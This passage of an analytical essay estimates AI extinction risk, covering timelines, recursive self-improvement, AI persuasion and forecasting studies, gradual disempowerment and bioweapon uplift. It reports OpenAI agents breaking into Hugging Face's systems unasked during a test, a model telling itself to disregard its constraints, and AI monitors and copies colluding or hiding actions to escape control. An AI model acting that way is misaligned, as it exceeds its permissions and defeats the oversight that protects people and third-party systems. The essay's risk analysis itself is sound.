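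This is the best evidence on the skeptics' side, because it comes from actual work. But it covers only a few months, and people tend to give better agents harder tasks, which could hold the measured success rate down while ability rises. It also doesn't contradict METR's study of Anthropic, because an agent that needs help with every long task can still double the speed of research if people are there to help.

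METR's November update also supports the distinction between tidy and messy work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to research, where choosing the right question matters as much as answering it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on a test of high-value work in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. A low score on a new test is weak evidence about AI in the 2050s, though, because scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

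Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI run simulated vending machines and manage a real café and shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The gap could close within a few years if it comes from a shortage of training on messy work, but a long wait for general AI is plausible if models can't acquire judgement without years of feedback on slow decisions.

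### The risk by 2050 and by 2100

A practitioner who is certain that general AI can't arrive before 2055 still gets 6.2% for 2100 from the worked example, but only 0.2% for 2050. The low figure depends on her certainty. If she allows a 10% chance that general AI arrives by 2050, and keeps the worked example's ratio of superintelligence to a stall near human level, her total is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 7.75% = 0.955%,

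or about 1%. With the 40% chance implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the total for 2050 is 3.2%. Both figures are probably somewhat high, since they ignore how little time would be left for harm. By 2100 the panel's 80% leaves P(N) at 0.2, which happens to be the invented value in the worked example, so a fairly skeptical panel produces no reduction at all at the longer horizon.

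The wording of a survey question can move the expected date of HLMI from one side of 2050 to the other. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, by around 2040, and the second group's within 34 years, by around 2057. An estimate of risk by 2050 would depend heavily on which group's answers one trusted.

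If general AI arrives late, the risk of extinction by 2100 falls slightly, but this may only be because the catastrophe is delayed, not because it is less likely. If a superintelligence arrives in 2085 and causes extinction in 2110, that extinction would count towards an estimate of the risk by 2150 but not by 2100.

### Whether the extra time makes AI safer

Delay has a lasting effect only if it changes the conditional risks. Suppose that each decade of delay cuts r_S by a quarter, because researchers learn more about controlling AI and governments build institutions to oversee it. After three decades r_S is 10% × 0.75³, or about 4.2%, and the total for 2100 is

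0.04% + 0.2% + 0.6 × 4.22% = 2.77%,

or about 2.8%. The quarter is as invented as the other inputs, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Change in r_S per decade of delay | Risk by 2100 after one decade | Risk by 2100 after three decades |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Falls by a quarter | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Falls by a tenth | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| No change | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Rises by a tenth | 6.8% | 8.2% |
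| Rises by a quarter | 7.7% | 12.0% |

The risk would fall by half only if safety research made steady progress for thirty years on machines that don't exist yet. Some skeptics deny that this is possible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing specific safeguards for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If he is right, useful work can begin only when general AI is close. Researchers would then get the same few years whether it arrived in 2035 or 2065, and the delay would not reduce the risk. A practitioner can't consistently claim both that there is plenty of time to prepare and that preparation is impossible until the machines arrive.

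Littman said this in 2015, when there was less to study. Some of today's tests of misbehaving agents may carry over to later systems, which is a reason to expect some benefit from delay. The size of the benefit depends on whether general AI resembles today's models. A practitioner who expects it to take thirty years has less reason to expect that resemblance than one who expects it in five.

Delay could also increase the risk. Thirty more years of chip-making would give the world far more computing power to scale up a new method. Companies and armies would depend more on AI, and there would be more robots and automated factories for a hostile system to take over. More groups would be able to build general AI, including some that don't care about safety.

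Although Karpathy doubted how much agents could do and how soon, he told Patel that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of control and understanding, as people add AI to everything and fewer of them know how it works. He imagined many competing systems, some of which go rogue while others fight them off. On this view, slow progress isn't especially reassuring, because people can lose control a little at a time over decades.

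The middle of the table seems more plausible than either end. Slow progress in capabilities gives safety research a better chance of keeping up and gives institutions time to learn. But a fall of a quarter every decade would require governments and companies to keep working on a danger that most people consider distant, and the more confident they are that general AI is far off, the less likely they are to fund that work.

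### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the deep learning team Google Brain, gave the best-known argument for leaving the problem until later. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is far off, that it will be easy to manage when it comes, and that hardly anyone is trying to create the conditions for it.

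*AI Risk Skepticism* quotes a reply to the last point from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell says the world already devotes enormous resources to making AI more capable. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Russell is right that developers are trying to build general AI, which makes Ng's comparison misleading. His reply shows that a distant date is no reason to leave out safety measures, since a system built in 2060 would need them as much as one built next year, but it doesn't show that general AI will come soon.

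Ng's comparison also conflates "unlikely" with "not yet urgent". A skeptic who calls catastrophe unlikely should be able to say which term in the formula is small. "Not yet urgent" is a claim about when to start work. A practitioner could accept a 6.2% risk by 2100 and still think that money spent on safety today would do more good if spent in 2040, when researchers will know what kind of machine they are dealing with. That position is coherent, but it gives her no reason to report a lower risk.

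It also requires her to know roughly when general AI will arrive and how long the safety work will take. If the work takes 15 years and general AI arrives in 2055, she can wait until 2040 to start. If general AI arrives in 2045 instead, the work will finish ten years too late. Uncertainty about the date is a reason to start earlier, although Ng has also argued that the future is too uncertain for such concerns to be worth considering. If the work takes 20 years and begins in 2030, it will finish in 2050. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, there is roughly a 40% chance that AGI will have arrived by then.

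## Could AI stall near human level?

A practitioner can expect general AI within ten years and still doubt that machines will far surpass the best people. To lower P(S) for 2100 by much, she has to argue that something will keep AI near human level for most of the century. Showing that superintelligence needs a breakthrough, as 69.6% of respondents to the Cybernews poll thought, isn't enough, because someone could make that breakthrough well before 2100.

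### Learning from people

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote. If it only imitates its sources, it should never know anything that all of them failed to see. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that texts record ideas after somebody has found words for them, and leave out the thinking that produced them. He also asks what objective a developer could train a model on to make it discover calculus or quantum mechanics. (Klainerman doubts that general AI is near, too, but his argument would apply even if it were.)

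Imitation alone does not strictly limit a model to human level. If five experts each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A model that learns to give their most common answer therefore outperforms each of them, though it still won't find an answer that none of them would have given.

Reinforcement learning can remove that limit, because the model learns from results. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far better than any person. Klainerman reports that OpenAI said on 8 September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics that carries a Millennium Prize. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts on 6 October. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed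 results are correct.

He denies that they show AI can invent concepts. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained when such formulas exist by studying the symmetries of the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. AI could surpass everyone at proving theorems while people still develop the theories. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls such confident predictions irresponsible.

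Nobody has settled that dispute, but a ceiling that applies only to inventing theories would leave AI superhuman at a lot of other work. It would also offer little protection, because AI can practise some of its most dangerous skills without a human example to copy. When it tries to break into a computer network, for example, it can check whether the attempt worked, just as it can check a proof of a theorem.

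### Tasks with little room for improvement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. People have always become more powerful by making tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to compare AI with an unaided person. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

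"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one of them, because it rewards fast calculation. In many other areas, the paper argues, people are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that is random and so can't be predicted. For example, nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance.

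Narayanan and Kapoor name two areas where they expect this limit to hold. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams and have simple automated tools. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says both predictions are already false or soon will be, citing the history of chess as a parallel.

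### The forecasting prediction

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The victory doesn't meet the terms of the prediction. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics. The scoring rewarded entrants whose forecasts were closest for longest, which probably helps a bot that checks the news constantly. A forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies says in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such wins are more like exhibition results than strict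 head-to-head tests.

Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, held a stricter test between January and April. It compared the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the leading bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

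This test is closer to the terms because it used a team of trained people. The bots did not outperform them, but the gap shrank by almost 19 points in about a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. According to the columnist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, superforecasters score 68.9 on this benchmark, the best specialised AI 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The company has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair, because today's superforecasters can use AI and the prediction explicitly allows people some automated help.

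Another problem, which Dominus (2026) raises in *The Copier Line*, is that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by 11 August did demonstrably better on these questions than the price they were given. Parity on such questions could therefore mean that the best AI and the superforecasters are about equally good at not making the market's forecast worse.

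By November, AI equaled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Experts told him it was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The prediction has held so far, because nobody has shown AI meaningfully outperforming a trained team with tools. But AI reached parity quickly, and the prediction will fail if the trend continues much longer.

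Whether AI keeps getting better at forecasting depends on how much of the future anyone could predict. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. If the simple models were already near the limit, AI has little room to improve on them. Alexander answers that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain. He adds that the markets' small gain in sports was half the gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

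Geopolitics seems to leave more room for forecasting skill than sports does. On Metaculus questions, professionals beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.13 points of Brier score, a measure of squared error, while the markets in the sports study beat it by 0.04. Alexander gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass top human forecasters. His odds rest partly on loose analogies, but he is right that sports results can't establish a limit for politics. Some limit must exist, just as weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, but there is no particular reason for it to be at the level of the best human forecasters.

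### The persuasion prediction

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the debaters still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

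In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

These results don't meet the terms of the prediction either. Changing your mind about a policy is not acting against your own interest. Giving money away has a cost, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus on the grounds that people often give to charity voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues call their £1 donation low-stakes. AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. These experiments don't show whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at talking people out of their savings, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve an experiment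 that tested this.

The evidence counts more against the reasoning behind the prediction than against the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor believe skilled persuaders are near the limit of persuasion and that speed is irrelevant in most areas. In these experiments, AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

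Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a debater who used AI to draft her messages would have done just as well. The experiment prevented this by disabling copy and paste. The reply is probably correct, but it shows how much their view depends on comparing AI with people who use AI. They concede that in chess the human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. If the same becomes true of persuasion or research, having a human on the team will keep people safe only if the AI does what the human wants.

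### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Many arguments for superintelligence rely on AI improving AI. François Chollet disputed this in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings, culture and tools, so a better brain alone achieves little. He also wrote that scientists already improve their own methods, yet science advances at a roughly steady pace despite a huge increase in researchers, because discoveries get harder to make. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some knowledge requires drug trials or economic experiments on real people, and that societies will limit how fast anyone can run them.

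Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the question into one that data could answer. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and computers fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

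s + a × c > 1

In the formula s + ac, s is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of further improvement, a is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. With the invented values s = 0.3, a = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.7 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that a = 1, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

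Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and find that the percentage has been rising.

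Evidence from inside the AI labs is also mixed. Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its research pace, while METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. These can both be true because capabilities also improve when a company buys more computers.

A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% instead of 15%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If the other quantities in the model stay constant, progress eventually becomes 2.5 times as fast as outside inputs alone would make it, because 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Those inputs are still growing quickly. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has the total stock of AI chips growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The absence of an intelligence explosion is therefore weak evidence for a stall.

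The bottlenecks could get worse. Another estimate they cite is that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, so AI researchers with better ideas might have to wait for chips to test them. Some improvements also have low ceilings, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If training needs two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one, then even eliminating that one's computing time would cut the total only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the other process dominates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar slowdown, in which improvements get harder as capability advances, and adds a delay before each one benefits research.

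Shortages of chips, experiments and data could slow AI at any level, so it would be a coincidence if they stopped it just after it matched a good expert. Chess programs beat the human champion in 1997 and kept improving. Only the argument about learning from people gives a reason for AI to stop near human level, and that argument is weakest where a computer can check the answers. Skeptics have a good case that AI will pass through the human range slowly, but this would hardly lower P(S) for 2100 unless it took many decades.

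### How far a stall lowers the estimate

Suppose that the skeptic is nevertheless right. In the worked example, the 0.6 probability of superintelligence moves to H, and the total becomes

0.2 × 0.2% + 0.8 × 1% = 0.84%,

or about 0.8% instead of 6.2%. Almost all of what remains comes from human-level AI, so the result depends on r_H, which so far has hardly mattered. If r_H is 5% instead of 1%, the total is 4.0%.

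A higher r_H also raises the estimate for somebody who does expect superintelligence, so a fair comparison uses the same r_H for both:

| r_H | Risk by 2100 with the original P's | Risk by 2100 if AI certainly stalls | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 87% |
| 2% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 75% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 43% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% | None |

In the last row human-level AI is as dangerous as superintelligence, and it makes no difference whether AI stalls.

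Certainty that AI would stall is again hard to justify. A skeptic who is 80% sure that general AI would stall, and keeps r_H at 1%, still has a P(S) of 0.16. Her total extinction risk is 2.3%, and about 70% of it comes from superintelligence.

### Speed, copies and coordination

An AI that thinks no better than a good expert could still work much faster. In the persuasion experiments, which come close to measuring this advantage, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters at human speed and more persuasive at its own speed. *Telling the Future* says that a language model can do a week's forecasting research in half an hour, which is 80 times as fast for a 40-hour week.

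AI systems can also be copied. Training a human virologist takes decades, but a company that has trained an AI virologist can run as many copies as its computers allow. A million copies working day and night at human speed would put in as many hours as 4.2 million people working 40 hours a week. A terrorist group, a dictator or anyone else who gained control of them would have a workforce that would not resign or inform the police.

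Copies of a model may also coordinate more easily than people do. Human conspiracies often fail because the members want different things and somebody talks. Copies have the same training, so if one has a goal that its developers didn't intend, the others probably have it too. OpenAI's agents have already worked together without permission, in the break-in at Hugging Face.

These advantages have limits. Ten thousand researchers don't make discoveries ten thousand times as fast as one, especially if they all have the same blind spots and are waiting for the same laboratory experiment. The copies' similarity also helps the people in charge, because a fault found in one copy is probably in all of them and can be corrected everywhere at once. If speed and numbers still let the copies outperform whole research fields, they count as superintelligence under Genewein and colleagues' definition. Anyone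 who prefers to keep them in H has to raise r_H accordingly.

Human-level AI should also be easier to supervise than superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires, auditing and monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Inspectors are more likely to understand the plans of a system that is about as capable as they are. But a person can't read everything that a system writes at 80 times human speed, so other AIs have to do much of the monitoring. If those AIs are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same faults or share the same unintended goals.

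An r_H well below r_S is reasonable because people could detect and correct more of what human-level AI does wrong. A value as low as 1% is harder to defend by pointing out that humans are not very dangerous, since no human group has ever had millions of fast, identical members.

### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that requires neither superintelligence nor rebellion. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where they have few formal rights. If AI does the same work more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to replace people, who then lose that influence.

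A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-funded governments do now. People with less income would also have less political power, and so less ability to protect the income they had left. In the worst case, an economy that no longer served people could take over the land and energy they need to survive. Karpathy expects a similarly gradual loss of control.

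One reply is that people would still own the machines and could still vote. If AI does what its owners ask, it could warn them that they were losing influence and suggest remedies. But competition weakens this reply, because a company that heeds the warning and keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. Knowing about the problem is therefore not enough without a law that binds both companies. Many people also own no shares in AI companies, and many live in countries where voting changes nothing.

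Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to work in people's favour, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so. They also argue that work loses its value once machines can do it, so people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do, as they did when factories replaced manual labour. These arguments are good if AI remains unreliable, but less convincing if AI is as reliable as a good employee and can also specify and check the work, which general AI presumably could.

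The slow pace is the better reason for hope. Voters and governments would have years to notice falling wages and to tax or regulate AI. They have responded to such changes before, but they would have to act while they still had the influence to do so.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who have lost all influence may still be alive, and r_H counts only deaths. Suppose human-level AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone by 2100 and a further 7% chance of leaving people permanently powerless. A practitioner who is certain that AI will stall near human level should then answer 0.8% if asked about extinction alone, and about 6.4% if the question also includes disempowerment, as Grace and colleagues' question does.

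## Could AI cause extinction without reaching general intelligence?

A practitioner who is certain that general AI will never arrive still needs to estimate r_N, the extinction risk from systems that fall short of it. The exact value hardly matters for most other people. In the worked example, raising r_N from 0.2% to 1% raises total extinction risk only from 6.2% to 6.4%, but the same change makes this practitioner's total five times as large.

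Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could threaten human survival without being general or matching human intelligence. They called extinction by this route conceivable, which rules out an r_N of exactly zero but doesn't indicate its size. They also thought the systems of 2020 posed no such risk, because their abilities and uses were too limited.

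*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) focuses on known threats that AI could make worse. In that case, r_N should include only the risk that AI adds. Suppose an engineered plague has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone by 2100 without AI, and AI raises this to 0.15%. AI then accounts for 0.05 percentage points of the risk.

### What it would take to kill everyone

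In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked through how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed, and left aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

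Vermeer thinks people would survive even if AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, which number more than 12,000. Humans live in too many places to target, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Pathogens are a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could get a few hundred million tonnes of them produced without international monitors noticing.

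According to Vermeer, AI could not cause extinction by accident. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because causing extinction would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

That last requirement would be hard to meet without general AI, because a system that could keep its own power supply, factories and transport running after its human helpers had died would qualify as general AI under most definitions. People could make up for some of what a weaker system lacked. A group that wanted everyone dead could supply the objective and use AI as a tool, but its members would have to keep working while society collapsed and the weapon threatened them too.

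*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* calls RAND's study overconfident because it leaves out scenarios in which people lose control of AI. An AI might manipulate the media so that people never resist, or steal money and use it to hire people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a related worry about an AI that could start with almost nothing and develop better weapons than people have (CNN report, published by Scripps News, September 2026). These objections are much stronger against a low r_S than against a low r_N. A system short of general intelligence is unlikely to invent a weapon that nobody at RAND had thought of, so a study of known threats is a reasonable guide to what it could do.

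In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complains that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable. Nobody can run the whole experiment, but researchers can test individual steps. One convincing scenario would also have been enough to refute RAND's hypothesis. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

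### Help with biological weapons

Biology is the route with the most direct evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This was a precaution and doesn't mean the companies had seen a model give meaningful help. They were responding partly to results from written tests. On difficult questions about laboratory virology, experts averaged 22%, novices using language models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

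In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

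The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

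The trial had only nine successes on its main measure, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models but does little to rule out a modest one. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

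How long the result remains reassuring depends on why the novices failed. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio analysed what the participants and models wrote to each other and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models might not help much with a lack of manual skill, but developers are more likely to be able to fix bad advice, so a repeat of the trial with newer models could turn out differently.

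Even good advice on one task may not help an attacker much. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that every step in a long project has to succeed. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance, the overall chance of success is about 0.8%. If AI made one step certain, that would only double, to 1.6%. But if AI raised every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would be 8.2%, roughly ten times what it was. Small gains are therefore harmless only if they are confined to a few steps, and Olvera thinks they are, because most of the difficult steps involve physical work.

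Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts extinction scenarios. He told CNN that assembling a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, except that temperature, order and surroundings also have to be right. He added that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies. This is a strong argument that a lone amateur would fail, but it is weaker when applied to a government, which can buy supplies legally and employ people who already know how to use them.

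The novice trial doesn't cover trained people either. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts is a better measure of existential risk because experts will reach dangerous abilities first. Experts also have access to specialised tools. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models trained on genomes designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. These models are not general AI, so a practitioner can be right about the limits of AI in general and still underestimate what it can do in biology.

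Few people have both the skill and the wish to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that successful attacks are extremely rare, and that AI could narrow the gap between those who want to carry one out and those who know how. Far fewer people want to kill everyone, including themselves. AI could therefore make a deadly attack considerably more likely while adding very little to the probability of extinction.

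### AI in nuclear decisions

Khlaaf doubts that AI could simply take over nuclear weapons, because nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet and must meet much stricter engineering standards than ordinary software. She mentions that somebody had to use a USB drive to bring in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Stuxnet shows that a physical gap makes an attack much harder, but that a determined attacker with human help can cross it.

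AI could contribute to a nuclear war without controlling any missiles if officers relied on it to interpret radar data or recommend a response. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 report with Critch, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that people increasingly leave life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war.

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in a million, and the system never misses one but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. It is right on 99.99% of days, yet about 99% of its alarms are false, and a false alarm comes every 27 years on average. Officers who knew this would check before acting, but those who knew only that the system had been right every day for 20 years might not, especially if they had only a few minutes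 to decide.

Such a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people. The CNN report describes a general understanding that nuclear weapons can end all human life, but RAND's team argues otherwise. If the team is right, using AI in nuclear decisions adds a lot to the risk of catastrophe but hardly anything to r_N.

### Attacks on infrastructure and agents without permission

Cyberattacks require less physical work than biological weapons, so AI faces fewer obstacles in carrying them out. An attack that shut down electricity, water and payments across a continent for months could kill very many people. It would do the least harm to the people who depend least on these systems, including some of the isolated communities that RAND's team thought would be hardest to eliminate.

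RAND has run an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary American president during a cyberattack. About a week into the fictional crisis, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks for unknown reasons. The organisers invented the crisis to find out what governments would need to respond, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

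Part of the scenario became less hypothetical in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Nobody had told them to break in; they did it to complete their task. In September OpenAI reported more cases of misbehaviour, including an unreleased model that told itself to "disregard its normal constraints".

These incidents show that agents can do unauthorised harm long before anyone agrees that they are generally intelligent, but not that they could escape human control for good. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. The assessment predates the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason to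 be less confident about some of those limits, particularly on getting into other people's systems. In biology, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen on its own initiative.

The Hugging Face agents wanted to finish a task, and an agent with that kind of goal has no reason to pursue the last survivors of a disaster it has caused. It could do enormous damage on the way to its goal, but extinction by any of RAND's routes would require it to continue after the task had stopped mattering. (Human-level systems, with far more ability to sustain themselves, are a different case.)

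### How often would a catastrophe become an extinction?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

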